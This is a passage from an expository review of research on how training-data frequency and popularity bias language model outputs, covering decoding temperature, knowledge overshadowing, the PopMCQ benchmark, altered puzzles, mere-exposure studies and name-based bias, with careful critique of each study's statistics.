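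In *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a related correction while Qwen3 and Llama 3 models were writing. At every step, they subtracted a fraction of the model's empty-prompt scores from its current scores, which has the same effect as dividing probabilities. With a common sampling method, the share of repeated word pairs in Qwen3-8B's text fell from 81 to 59 percent. Llama 3's accuracy on trivia questions rose from 50 to 53 percent. That difference could be due to chance, although accuracy rose with all nine sampling methods they tried.

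These gains may not come from removing the prior, because the method also penalised recently used words and made the models more confident. Ding and colleagues compared several neutral prompts and found that none was best for every task. This makes a model's prior hard to measure, since the result depends on which prompt counts as neutral.

### How a small lead becomes the only answer

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so every user gets the same answer, however small its lead. If a model gives five face creams probabilities of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent, greedy decoding recommends the first cream to every user, while sampling from those probabilities would recommend it to about 40 percent of them.

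Between greedy decoding and purely proportional draws, software can adjust a setting called the temperature. It divides every score by a number T before applying the softmax, which changes the probabilities to

p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σⱼ p(j)^(1/T).

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The most likely cream's probability rises from 40 to 56 percent at a temperature of 0.5, to 80 percent at 0.2 and to 95 percent at 0.1. The combined probability of the three least likely creams falls from 30 percent to below 1 percent at 0.2. A hundred identical greedy answers therefore show which cream is most likely, but not whether its probability is 40 or 99 percent.

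Counting only a model's top predictions has the same effect. In Macocco and colleagues' data, when one token was twice as common as another in the text, Pythia-12B made it the top prediction roughly 2.5 times as often. Even a model with perfectly accurate probabilities could produce this pattern, because the count ignores every case where a word ranks second, so the pattern alone doesn't show an excessive preference for common words.

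A temperature of 1 does not guarantee varied answers from a chatbot. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to pick one of five options at random, with probabilities of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent. They asked 200 times at a temperature of 1, and it picked the 40 percent option every time.

The cause was the model's own probabilities. In tasks like this, the gap between the two highest scores ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. A gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to one, whereas a 70–30 split requires a gap of only 0.85. Reducing the gap from 14 to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2. Yet GPT-4o gave almost exactly the right probabilities when the researchers asked it to describe the distribution instead of drawing from it. They linked the failure largely to post-training.

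The favourites in these experiments were not simply the most common tokens. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 percent of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52 percent. The number 1 is surely far more common in ordinary text than either. People may write 42 unusually often when they want a number that seems random, and the model could be following its frequency in that context alone. If so, total mentions in the training text would be the wrong count for predicting the default.

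### Testing popularity judgements against exact counts

Mozafari and colleagues also compared their exact counts of entity mentions in OLMo's 7.4 trillion training tokens with the models' answers about the entities' popularity. The 2,000 entities were people, places, organisations, works of art and products. For each type, they took the 200 most mentioned and 200 least mentioned from a random sample of 5,000.

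They questioned two models trained on this text, OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B, in two ways. They asked for a popularity score from 0 to 1,000 and averaged three answers. They also presented pairs of entities of the same type, asked which was more popular, and took the majority of three answers. To turn these comparisons into a ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity a strength s such that

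P(i beats j) = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j)).

An entity with a strength of 3 should thus beat one with a strength of 1 in three comparisons out of four.

The table shows the average rank correlation of each measure with the training counts.

| Measure | All entities | 200 most mentioned | 200 least mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B model, comparing pairs | 0.795 | 0.509 | 0.308 |
| 32B model, giving scores | 0.753 | 0.358 | 0.243 |
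| 7B model, comparing pairs | 0.737 | 0.450 | 0.283 |
| 7B model, giving scores | 0.614 | 0.302 | 0.235 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.408 | 0.101 |

Mozafari and colleagues concluded that training counts largely explain the models' judgements of popularity. Their main evidence is that the 32B model's comparisons matched the counts more closely (0.795) than page views did (0.755).

Both figures are inflated because the sample leaves out the middle. A judge who could tell the well-known entities from the obscure ones but ranked them at random within each group would still get a correlation of about 0.75, because the difference between two groups of equal size accounts for three-quarters of the variation in rank. The correlations within the groups are more informative and are modest, at 0.51 among the most mentioned entities and 0.31 among the least mentioned.

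The comparison between 0.795 and 0.755 also does not show that the models follow training counts more closely than real popularity. All the published correlations are with training counts, so the models' answers could correlate with page views just as well or better.

Even a perfect match with the counts would not show a bias, because "Which is more popular?" has a right answer. When one entity is famous and the other is obscure, the right answer is usually the one people write about more, and a well-informed person would choose it too. The larger model may match the counts more closely because it knows more about what is popular.

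The study shows that these models can judge popularity in a way that reflects how often things appeared in their training text. This holds to some extent even for obscure entities, whose page views hardly match those counts. A model could use this information when a prompt leaves the choice open, but the study does not show that it does. For example, the same model might correctly identify the more famous of two face creams and then recommend one based on price.

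## When a familiar answer wins against the prompt

The product of 23 and 18 is 414, however often people write about either number. Arithmetic therefore suits a test of the override claim, because the prompt fully determines the answer. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, used GPT-J and two smaller models that had learned from the Pile, a public collection of English text. They counted how often each number occurs there, then had the models add or multiply numbers below 100 and numbers from 1 to 50. Their main measure was the difference in accuracy between common and rare numbers:

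gap = accuracy(most common 10%) − accuracy(least common 10%).

After two solved examples, GPT-J got 36 percent of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on common numbers than on rarer ones. It got 88 percent of the additions right, with a gap of 17 points. Even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, GPT-J's training data. The gap almost disappeared when the task was to convert decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

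Frequency may not be the whole cause, because small and round numbers are common in text and also easier to multiply. GPT-J did over 20 points better with 24 than with 23, even though they are about the same size. However, one pair is not enough to rule out the effect of other differences between numbers.

Low accuracy on rare numbers is also not enough to show that a familiar answer has displaced the right one. A model may get 23 × 18 wrong by giving a number unrelated to any familiar question. Researchers have to check whether the wrong answers match familiar ones.

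Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, tested Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code, on 12 pairs of operations, asking for a function in each order. They expected programmers to use one order more often, such as squaring numbers and then adding them rather than adding numbers and then squaring the sum. Codex got 50 percent right in the order they expected to be more common and 17 percent right in the other. Where the change of order led to an error, 75 percent of the programs used the more common order instead. For example, when the prompt asked for the square of a sum, Codex named its function "square_sum" but squared the inputs before adding them.

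This is the result we would expect if a familiar answer overrode the prompt, but the evidence is thin. If Codex wrote one program per request, 50 and 17 percent of 12 are six and two, so the 75 percent may be based on only four programs. Jones and Steinhardt also assumed, without counting, which order is more common.

### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding is mechanical, so an odd sentence should be no harder to decode than a likely one.

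The likelihood of the correct answer as a piece of text affected the accuracy of o1, the first OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that an early version of o1 correctly decoded 92 percent of encoded messages when the decoded text was likely, but only 47 percent when it was least likely. Three other tasks showed the same tendency, including reversing a list of words. The same group had found it in five older models in 2023.

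A sentence can be likely even if nobody has written it before, so its probability is not the same as its training frequency. The effect is still a case of prior expectations competing with the prompt. If a model sometimes shifts a letter wrongly, favouring likely sentences will correct some of its mistakes and introduce others.

McCoy and colleagues also compared common and rare versions of the same task. For instance, the cipher that shifts letters by 13 is common on the internet, while the one that shifts them by 12 is rare. The older models were often much worse at the rare versions, but o1 was about equally good at both. It scored 100 percent when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 percent when using the second letters, although it used far more reasoning tokens for the latter.

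The gap between common and rare versions of a task returned when the tasks became harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It was also better at decoding messages with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, except when the message was highly probable text. A frequency effect can therefore go unseen when a model gets nearly everything right.

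Current models are far more capable than the September 2024 version of o1, so its 47 percent result is weak evidence of how often they would fail at such a cipher. A model that can run a short program also doesn't have to shift the letters itself, and McCoy and colleagues suggested running code as a possible remedy.

### Knowledge overshadowing

In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied cases in which a model satisfies one condition in a question and ignores another. When they asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, it named Fei-Fei Li, but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in OLMo's training text and none of female ones. The second count must be too low, since the model presumably learned Fei-Fei Li's name from that text. A handful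 of chosen examples cannot show how common such errors are.

The researchers therefore moved on to training data they controlled. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up with two groups of statements, A and B, that share some wording. In one example, "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". The shared wording is X ("Happy"), the distinguishing words are a and b ("New" and "Groundhog"), and the answers are Y(A) and Y(B) ("Year" and "Day"). The training data has m statements from group A and n from group B, and m is larger than n.

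A model that used only X and always answered Y(A) would be right m/(m + n) of the time, which is 99 percent when A is 100 times as common. To get the remaining cases right, it has to learn from few examples that b changes the answer. If it doesn't, its probabilities after "Happy Groundhog" resemble those after "Happy" alone, and it answers "Year".

To measure this, the researchers divided the rate at which the model gives the common answer to the rare question by the rate at which it gives that answer to the common question:

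R = p(Y(A) | X, b) / p(Y(A) | X, a).

If a model answers "Year" to 45 percent of the B prompts and 90 percent of the A prompts, R is 50 percent. Dividing by the A percentage accounts for models that have not fully learned even the common answers.

In the 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained five existing models further on invented facts, such as where a fictional event took place. They made one of two types of statement 10, 25, 50 or 100 times as common as the other. For questions about places, the error rate R of Llama 2 7B was 51, 59, 68 and 74 percent at these ratios. For the much smaller Pythia-410M, it was 30, 34, 43 and 60 percent. The rate rose with the ratio in all five models and for all four kinds of question (places, dates, gender and negation).

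This is much better evidence for the override claim than the arithmetic results, because the researchers set the frequencies themselves and the wrong answers they counted were the common answers.

The models still gave the clue some weight. Suppose that Llama 2 always answered the common question correctly and gave only the two possible answers to the rare one. At a ratio of 100 to 1, an error rate of 74 percent means odds of about 3 to 1 for the common answer. In the Bayesian terms used for the two towns called Paris, the clue lowered the model's odds for the common answer by a factor of roughly 34. The model gave the clue too little weight, because in the training data the clue fully determined the answer.

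### The fitted law and its limits

For the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on statements made of random tokens, so that no earlier knowledge could interfere. They varied one of three quantities at a time: the relative popularity P = m/n, the model's size S, and the relative length

L = (length of X + length of b) / length of b.

A clue of one token in a question of seven tokens gives an L of 7. The error rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity:

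R(P) = α log(P/P₀), R(L) = β log(L/L₀), R(S) = γ log(S/S₀),

where α, β, γ, P₀, L₀ and S₀ are fitted constants. Under this law, going from a ratio of 10 to 20 adds as many errors as going from 50 to 100.

The earlier Llama 2 figures for places fit this law well. A straight line through the error rates at ratios of 10 and 100 gives 60 percent at 25 and 67 percent at 50, close to the measured 59 and 68. The law cannot hold for every ratio, because it gives negative rates below P₀ and eventually exceeds 100 percent. Within the range they tested, Zhang and colleagues used it to predict error rates for models they trained further on ordinary language. The predictions were off by an average of 8 percent of the true rate, which is like predicting 54 percent when the true rate is 50.

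The evidence on model size is weaker. In the 2024 experiments with random tokens, five Pythia models, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, had average error rates of 77, 79, 78, 78 and 82 percent. Larger models from other families had rates around 90 percent, but they also differed in their earlier training. These results don't establish that today's largest models are the most prone to overshadowing.

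Zhang and colleagues regard overshadowing as a side effect of generalisation, the ability to apply a learned pattern to new cases. In support, they found in 2024 that the errors increased with weight decay, a training setting that discourages large parameter values and usually helps models generalise. They also derived an upper bound on a model's error for the common statements, which shrinks as m grows:

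error on new cases ≤ error in training + complexity term + √(log(1/δ) / 2m),

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. This is a reason to expect good performance on common statements. It does not prove that performance on rare ones must suffer, because the bound does not cover them.

A later paper, *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), traces overshadowing to competing pathways through a model's attention heads, which carry information between tokens. It proposes changing the number of connections in these pathways to reduce the errors.

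### Amplifying the neglected clue

The 2025 paper also proposes a correction, called CoDA, that works while the model is writing. The software removes one token at a time from the question and compares the model's predictions with and without it. If removing a word hardly matters, the model may be neglecting that word. The software then scores each candidate answer y by

log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question without the clue).

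Asked "Who is a famous African researcher in machine learning?", a model might answer Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Suppose it gives Bengio a probability of 30 percent and a suitable African researcher 10 percent. Without the word "African" in the question, the figures are 40 and 2 percent. Dividing each answer's probability with the word by its probability without it gives 0.75 for Bengio and 5 for the African researcher, who now ranks first. This is similar to dividing by an answer's probability after a neutral prompt, but here the neutral prompt is the same question without the clue. The software excludes tokens with less than 1 percent of the top token's probability to keep absurd answers from winning.

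With Llama 2 7B, CoDA raised accuracy from 29 to 42 percent on a test that asks for a proverb with an unusual last word. On questions about passages in which researchers had replaced the true answer with another name, accuracy rose from 8.5 to 27 percent. The correct response was the name in the passage, which the model still failed to give almost three times out of four. On Zhang and colleagues' own questions about dates, accuracy rose from 41 to 65 percent.

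### Famous wrong answers in multiple-choice questions

These experiments used invented facts or unusual requests. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested whether real fame misleads models on ordinary factual questions. Their test, PopMCQ, has 12,210 questions with four options each. GPT-4o suggested 20 wrong answers per question, and the researchers ranked them by Wikipedia page views. They then made six versions of each question, with the same correct answer but different wrong options:

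- three chosen at random
- the three most famous, all more famous than the correct answer
- three of decreasing fame, all more famous than the correct answer
- one very famous and two moderately famous
- three less famous than the correct answer
- one very famous and two obscure, with "None of the above" as the correct answer.

The tests covered several commercial models and 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 874 questions that require combining several facts.

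| Model | Random wrong options | More famous | Less famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

Making the wrong options more famous did not lower the open models' average accuracy, as it should have if fame drew models away from the truth. Across all 22 open models and four sets of questions, accuracy averaged 42.5 percent with random wrong options, 43.8 percent with more famous ones and 43.3 percent with less famous ones. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a very famous name may have little to do with the question and so be easy to rule out. That is plausible, but if so, any tendency to choose famous names was too weak to outweigh this effect.

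The commercial models did get worse. Claude's fall of 6.4 points is a net loss of about 56 questions, which is probably more than chance would produce. Some of the decline could be due to more convincing wrong answers, because GPT-4o rated the more famous ones as slightly more plausible. It is unclear why the stronger models would be more vulnerable than the weaker ones.

The comparison with less famous options is less useful than it looks, because many correct answers were so obscure that the researchers could not find three less famous wrong answers and reused the random options. This must have happened often, since the model's choices on the 874 questions in the table were, on average, slightly more famous than the correct answers. They would have been less famous if the correct answer were always the most famous option.

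### Why the headline correlation proves little

Abdallah and colleagues base their case mainly on a different result, a correlation of −0.89 between whether DeepSeek-V2-Lite's answer was correct and how famous its chosen option was. They report this correlation for the more famous wrong options and take it to mean that the model prefers famous wrong answers.

But in this version every wrong option is more famous than the correct one, so a model that makes an error for any reason will pick a more famous option. A program that chose letters at random would also produce a strongly negative correlation. Falcon-7B's accuracy was close to chance, at 26 percent compared with 25 for guessing, and its correlation was −0.87.

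The same problem affects the finding that 99.8 percent of errors went to a more famous option, even on questions that a model had answered correctly without seeing any options. The figure should be 100 percent by construction. The more interesting result is that models got only 52 percent of these questions right once the famous options appeared. But attributing this to fame would require knowing their accuracy on the same questions with random wrong options.

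Abdallah and colleagues also report that about 29 percent of the errors with more famous options were on questions the same model got right with less famous ones. But average accuracy was slightly higher with the more famous options, so at least as many answers must have been wrong with the less famous options and right with the more famous ones.

Another headline figure, that models chose "popular but wrong answers 66% of the time", is again the result for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on the 874 questions. This figure is the high-popularity selection rate, the share of choices that fall on the two most famous of the four options. The correct answer is the least famous option. DeepSeek was wrong 68.9 percent of the time, so if its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, two-thirds of them would fall on the top two, for a rate of 46 percent.

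The reported 66 percent is well above this and would be good evidence of a preference for fame if it followed the definition, but the published rates cannot all do so. For Claude, the correct answers (58.7 percent) and the top-two choices (50.5 percent) add up to 109 percent, although no choice can be both. Under the definition, the 66 percent would also mean that only 3 percent of the choices went to the third most famous option. The rates for every open model on these questions imply a similarly small share, which is hard to believe for Falcon-7B because its accuracy is near random. The published rates may instead count every option above some level of fame, which would include nearly all the wrong ones.

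The version with "None of the above" avoids this problem because only one of its options is very famous. Models chose the famous name 34 percent of the time and "None of the above", the correct answer, 11 percent of the time. If errors had been spread evenly over the three names, each would have been chosen about 30 percent of the time, so fame had only a small effect. Most of the failure came from a tendency to avoid "None of the above".

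### A correction that fits the test

Abdallah and colleagues propose a correction called PopDebias, which reduces each option's probability according to its fame. It multiplies the model's probability for option i by

w(i) = 1 − b × popularity(i) / highest popularity,

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The strength b comes from a statistical model fitted to a tenth of the questions, for which the right answers are known. This model estimates how much more famous the language model's choice is than the correct answer, using features such as the language model's confidence and the fame of its choice.

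In one of the worked examples, the language model assigns a probability of 40 percent to a wrong option with a popularity of 0.92, and 20 percent to the correct option, which has a popularity of 0.35. With b at 0.73, the weights are 0.27 for the wrong option and 0.72 for the correct one. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.107 and 0.144, so the correct option moves ahead. A last step moves all the probabilities towards 25 percent, which lowers the model's confidence without changing the order.

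The average accuracy of the open models rose from 43.8 to 75.8 percent when all the wrong options were more famous. It rose by 7 points with random wrong options and by 2.5 with less famous ones. For Falcon-7B, the average over the four sets of questions rose from 26.5 to 76.2 percent.

In this version of the test, the least famous option is always correct, so someone who always chose it would score 100 percent without reading the questions. PopDebias moves the model towards that rule. The extra information therefore comes from the test's design, since a model that was barely better than guessing cannot have already known three-quarters of the answers. A fairer test would make the correct answer the most famous of the four options as often as the least famous.

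### Altered versions of famous puzzles

In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat in a sealed box has an even chance of being alive when someone opens it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the cat is already dead when it goes into the box. GPT-4o correctly gave a 0 percent chance of finding it alive when the question was short. When the prompt listed the dead cat among the contents of the box, the model answered 50 percent, as in the original experiment.

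*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tests this kind of error on a larger scale, with 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions that have different solutions. Eleven leading models were almost perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions. They often repeated the familiar solution or an explanation that no longer fit the puzzle.

Poor results on altered puzzles could also mean that the new versions are harder. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) addresses this by making famous puzzles trivial while keeping most of the wording. It also includes versions that pose the same trivial problem in a different setting. Every model did better on these, so the models could solve the problems, but the familiar wording misled them. Newer models did better overall.

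The most recent of these tests, *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), uses questions that sound like riddles but have a literal answer. Nine state-of-the-art models treated 50 percent of these questions as if they contained a trick, compared with 83 percent of genuine riddles, so they only partly distinguished the two.

These studies are good evidence that a familiar text can override a prompt that closely resembles it. They are weaker evidence about the effect of frequency, because they do not compare puzzles that are common in training data with rare ones. The errors also depend on a near match in wording, and a shopper's request for a cream without ceramides does not closely match any single well-known text.

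### How far step-by-step reasoning helps

Models that write out their reasoning have more opportunity to notice a detail such as the dead cat. Simply asking models to do so had little effect in the overshadowing experiments. With Llama 2 7B, the request raised accuracy on the passages with replaced names from 8.5 to 19 percent but lowered accuracy on the questions about dates by one percentage point. In the 2024 experiments, the error rate on questions about celebrities fell from 83 to 79 percent for Llama 2 7B and rose from 86 to 87 percent for the 13B version when the models were asked to reason.

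Abdallah and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to think through each option. With the more famous wrong options, accuracy rose from 45.5 to 49.3 percent for Llama-3-8B and fell from 52.6 to 48.3 percent for Phi-4, a Microsoft model. This may not have tested reasoning, because the prompt ended with "Answer:" and the researchers' standard method reads the probabilities of the four answer letters at that point, before the model has written anything.

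Training a model to reason seems to help more than asking it to reason. The strongest evidence is that o1 succeeded on rare versions of tasks that older models often failed, although o1 may also have differed from them in other ways. The accuracy of o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, still fell from 70.1 to 64.5 percent on PopMCQ when the wrong options became more famous, about as large a drop as Claude's. When the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1 got the trivialised puzzles wrong, they usually gave the answer to the original puzzle.

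McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why reasoning might not remove a model's bias towards likely answers. The model produces its reasoning by the same next-token prediction as any other text, so each step may also be biased towards what is common. It may also generate several lines of reasoning and select one that ends in a plausible-looking answer. OpenAI gave users only o1's final answer and a count of its reasoning tokens, so McCoy and colleagues could not check either explanation.

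## Whether it matters if the mentions are good or bad

Mozafari and colleagues counted mentions in OLMo's training text without separating praise from criticism. Whether this matters depends on whether one wants to predict how often a model names a brand or what it says about it. A model might name a brand more often because people wrote about it more, whatever they wrote. It might also repeat their opinions once the brand comes up. Either could be true without the other. If both are, a model could keep naming a face cream that most people complain about, and then repeat the complaints.

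The way models learn gives some reason to expect that both the number of mentions and their tone matter. When a name comes next in the training text, pretraining moves its unembedding vector towards the model's internal state, whether the text is a complaint or a compliment. But the internal state represents the preceding text, including its tone. Thousands of angry posts about a cream should therefore mostly raise the score of the cream's name after other angry text. They should also raise it after a neutral question about creams, to the extent that the two internal states are alike. Only an experiment can show how similar they are.

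### Exposure and liking in people

Repeated exposure to a thing may make people like it more, as well as bring it to mind. Zajonc (1968) argued in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* that exposure alone is enough to increase liking. In one experiment, 72 people practised pronouncing Turkish-looking words such as "nansoma" and "enanwal", which they saw up to 25 times each. Zajonc then told them that the words were adjectives and had them guess how good or bad each meaning was. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them at most twice. If exposure made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 4,096.

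These words came without opinions, unlike most mentions of a brand, so a later experiment is a closer comparison. Zajonc, Markus and Wilson (1974), in *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*, showed 96 students photographs of men, again up to 25 times each. They told half the students that the men were distinguished scholars and scientists, and the other half that the men had committed serious crimes. Some students in each half saw only the photographs. The others also heard a field of research or a crime, such as "botany" or "arson", every time a face appeared.

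The researchers then fitted a line to each student's ratings of the men:

rating = a + b × log(n + 1),

where n is the number of times the student had seen the face. The constant a is the rating of a face the student had never seen, and b is how fast ratings rise with exposure.

For students who thought the men were criminals, a was lower. If they saw only the photographs, b was still positive, so they gave higher ratings to the faces they had seen more often, even though the researchers called the men criminals again just before the ratings. If they heard about a crime each time they saw a face, the line for their combined ratings was flat or sloped slightly downwards. The more often these students had seen a man, the less good and less honest they rated him, though they still rated him more handsome.

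Hostile text about a brand resembles the condition in which every showing came with a crime, since each mention brings its own complaint. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that people would come to like a brand they heard only bad things about. *Mere Exposure*, a later review, suggests that the exposure effect may be a form of conditioning in which the absence of anything unpleasant acts as the reward, which would fit this result. Liking also tends to level off and then fall if the exposures continue long enough.

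### Bad reviews and book sales

Familiarity can also help a product without making anyone like it. In *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity*, Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen (2010) used weekly sales figures from American bookshops to estimate how much sales of 244 novels rose or fell after a *New York Times* review. They classified a review as negative if fewer than half of its opinionated sentences were favourable.

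Good reviews raised sales by 32 to 52 percent, depending on how many books the author had already published. Bad reviews lowered sales by about 15 percent for authors with at least ten earlier books, but raised them by 45 percent for authors with at most one. Given the published standard errors, the true effect of bad reviews could be anything from a 2 percent fall to more than a doubling for new authors, and from a 29 percent fall to a 5 percent rise for established authors, whose estimate rests on only 23 books. The evidence that bad reviews affect the two groups differently is stronger than the evidence for either figure.

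Berger and colleagues think that readers remember a book's title and forget what the reviewer thought of the book. To test this, they had 252 people read a good or bad review of either a forthcoming John Grisham thriller or an invented novel. People who had just read a bad review of the invented novel were less willing to buy it than people who had read a good one. After a long series of other tasks, this difference had disappeared for the invented novel but remained for the Grisham book.

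In another experiment, a bad review made people more willing to buy the invented book than no review, although the result fell just short of statistical significance. The increase seemed to come from greater awareness of the book.

A language model may not lose the opinion sooner than the name. Pretraining stores both in the same parameters and has no equivalent of the delay between reading a review and visiting a shop. Still, the finding about new authors suggests that if hostile mentions help any brand, they should help one that the model would otherwise rarely name.

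### Common words tend to be pleasant

Positive words tend to be more common than negative ones in real text, so anyone studying the effect of tone has to account for frequency. Zajonc had 100 students choose the more desirable word from each of 154 pairs of opposites, such as "clean" and "dirty". In 126 pairs, the word most students preferred was also the more common one.

Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011), in *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, compared how pleasant words feel with how often they are used in English, German and Spanish. They took standard lists of words that people had rated for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a word feels) and put the ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. The English words averaged 0.05, close to neutral. When the researchers weighted each word by its frequency on the web, the average rose to 0.31. It rose from 0.02 to 0.20 in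 German and from −0.07 to 0.24 in Spanish.

There are many exceptions. "Party" and "sunrise" have the same positive valence, but "party" is about 20 times as common. Garcia and colleagues also calculated each word's self-information,

I(w) = −log P(w),

where P(w) is the word's share of all words, so that rare words have high values. Its correlation with valence was −0.37 in English, −0.33 in German and −0.40 in Spanish. A word's frequency thus accounts for only 11 to 16 percent of the variation in how pleasant it is. An earlier study with more than 10,000 English words had found no link between the two. Garcia and colleagues blame the way it collected its ratings, but their own English list has only 1,034 words.

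Even a modest correlation between how common a word is and how pleasant it is can mislead. A model that treats common words more favourably than rare ones may have learned to favour what is common, or it may have learned correctly that common words tend to be pleasant. The same problem arises with brands, because a famous brand usually has a reputation and is also mentioned often.

### Rare names and unpleasant words

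A study of American tweets shows how easily researchers can mistake rarity for hostility. Researchers often measure prejudice in text with a test that compares word vectors. If White names are closer than Black names to pleasant words such as "love", and further from unpleasant ones, the test indicates anti-Black bias. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas. The researchers trained word2vec vectors on a mixture of tweets from all the areas, then trained a separate copy further on 500,000 tweets from each area.

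The scores for apparent bias in each area's tweets had a correlation of 0.23 with residents' implicit bias, measured by reaction times. They had the same correlation with how much more warmly residents said they felt towards White people than Black people. However, areas with more racial resentment in surveys had less apparent bias in their tweets, with a correlation of −0.19.

The researchers then accounted for how often Black names appeared in each area's tweets relative to White names. The association with implicit bias fell from 0.23 to 0.06, and none of the five associations they tested remained statistically significant. Their explanation is that word2vec places rare words near other rare words, and unpleasant words are rarer than pleasant ones. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare in the tweets, so they end up near unpleasant words even if nobody has written anything hostile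 about them. Valentini and colleagues similarly found that changing a word's frequency can reverse a bias score.

The case is weaker for residential segregation, one of the five measures. Its association with the scores was −0.12 after adjusting for factors such as poverty and education, and also −0.12 after adjusting for name frequency. The second result was no longer statistically significant because the estimate was less certain.

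Models that read words in context give a less consistent picture. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, used 3,757 American first names and four models: BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. They counted the names in the models' training text, or in the closest public reconstruction of it. They then put each name into the sentence "This person's name is ___" and scored the resulting vector w as

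score(w) = (mean cos(w, pleasant) − mean cos(w, unpleasant)) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the name's similarities to all the pleasant and unpleasant words. The table shows how these scores correlated with frequency among the names most common in Asian, Black and Hispanic groups. A positive number means that rarer names were closer to unpleasant words.

| Model | With 25-word lists | With 8-word lists |
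|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| GPT-2 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| T5 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| XLNet | −0.14 | 0.02 |

Wolfe and Caliskan emphasise the 0.49 for BERT, but it disappears with the shorter lists. Only one of the other seven correlations is clearly positive. The results therefore do not show that language models in general associate rare names with unpleasantness. (Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, withdrew a different result from the paper because of a programming error. The correction does not affect this table.)

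Common names did not always have more favourable associations either. In BERT, the more common a woman's name was, the more closely the model associated it with family instead of career (correlation −0.55). Frequency strengthened a stereotype here, which would be hard to explain if it simply made associations more favourable. A simpler explanation is that more mentions gave BERT more chances to learn how women tended to be described in its training text. XLNet showed a weaker version of the same pattern, and GPT-2 and T5 did not show it.

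*Examining the Causal Impact of First Names on Language Models* (2023) reports that the frequency of a first name directly affects a model's answers in social reasoning tasks. This does not necessarily mean that rarer names lead to more negative answers.

### Names in the news

The best evidence that models pick up tone along with a name comes from tests with politicians' names. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) gave several models a first name and looked at what came next. After "Donald" alone, the largest version of GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 71 percent. In a sentence introducing "my best friend, Donald", the probability was still 34 percent, although such a sentence is unlikely to be about Donald Trump. For "Hillary" in the same sentence, the probability of "Clinton" was 47 percent.

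Factors other than the number of mentions also mattered. Robert Mueller, who led an investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 US election, appeared in the news over three times as often as Senator Bernie Sanders. But "Bernie" alone led to "Sanders" with a probability of 67 percent, and "Robert" alone did not lead to "Mueller". Robert is a much more common name than Bernie, so Sanders presumably accounts for a much larger share of the mentions of his first name than Mueller does.

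To measure tone, Shwartz and colleagues had eight models write 50 continuations of "Donald is a", and did the same for about 200 other first names. A sentiment classifier then scored how negative each continuation was, from 0 to 1. In the second-smallest version of GPT-2, the average was 0.63 for Donald and 0.35 across all names. Hillary was among the ten most negative names in all four versions of GPT-2, and Donald and Bernie were each in the top ten in three versions.

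The other models had fewer politicians among their most negative names. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, including news, while some of the others were trained mainly on fiction or Wikipedia. This suggests that the tone came from the training text, but Shwartz and colleagues did not measure how hostile that text was towards each person. The classifier was trained on film reviews and might also rate any account of a political fight as negative. The most negative name in the largest GPT-2 was Alice, which news coverage does not easily explain.

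Even so, these results suggest that frequent mention is probably not enough to make a model write favorably about someone. Famous politicians' names came up where they did not belong, and the text that followed was often unflattering.

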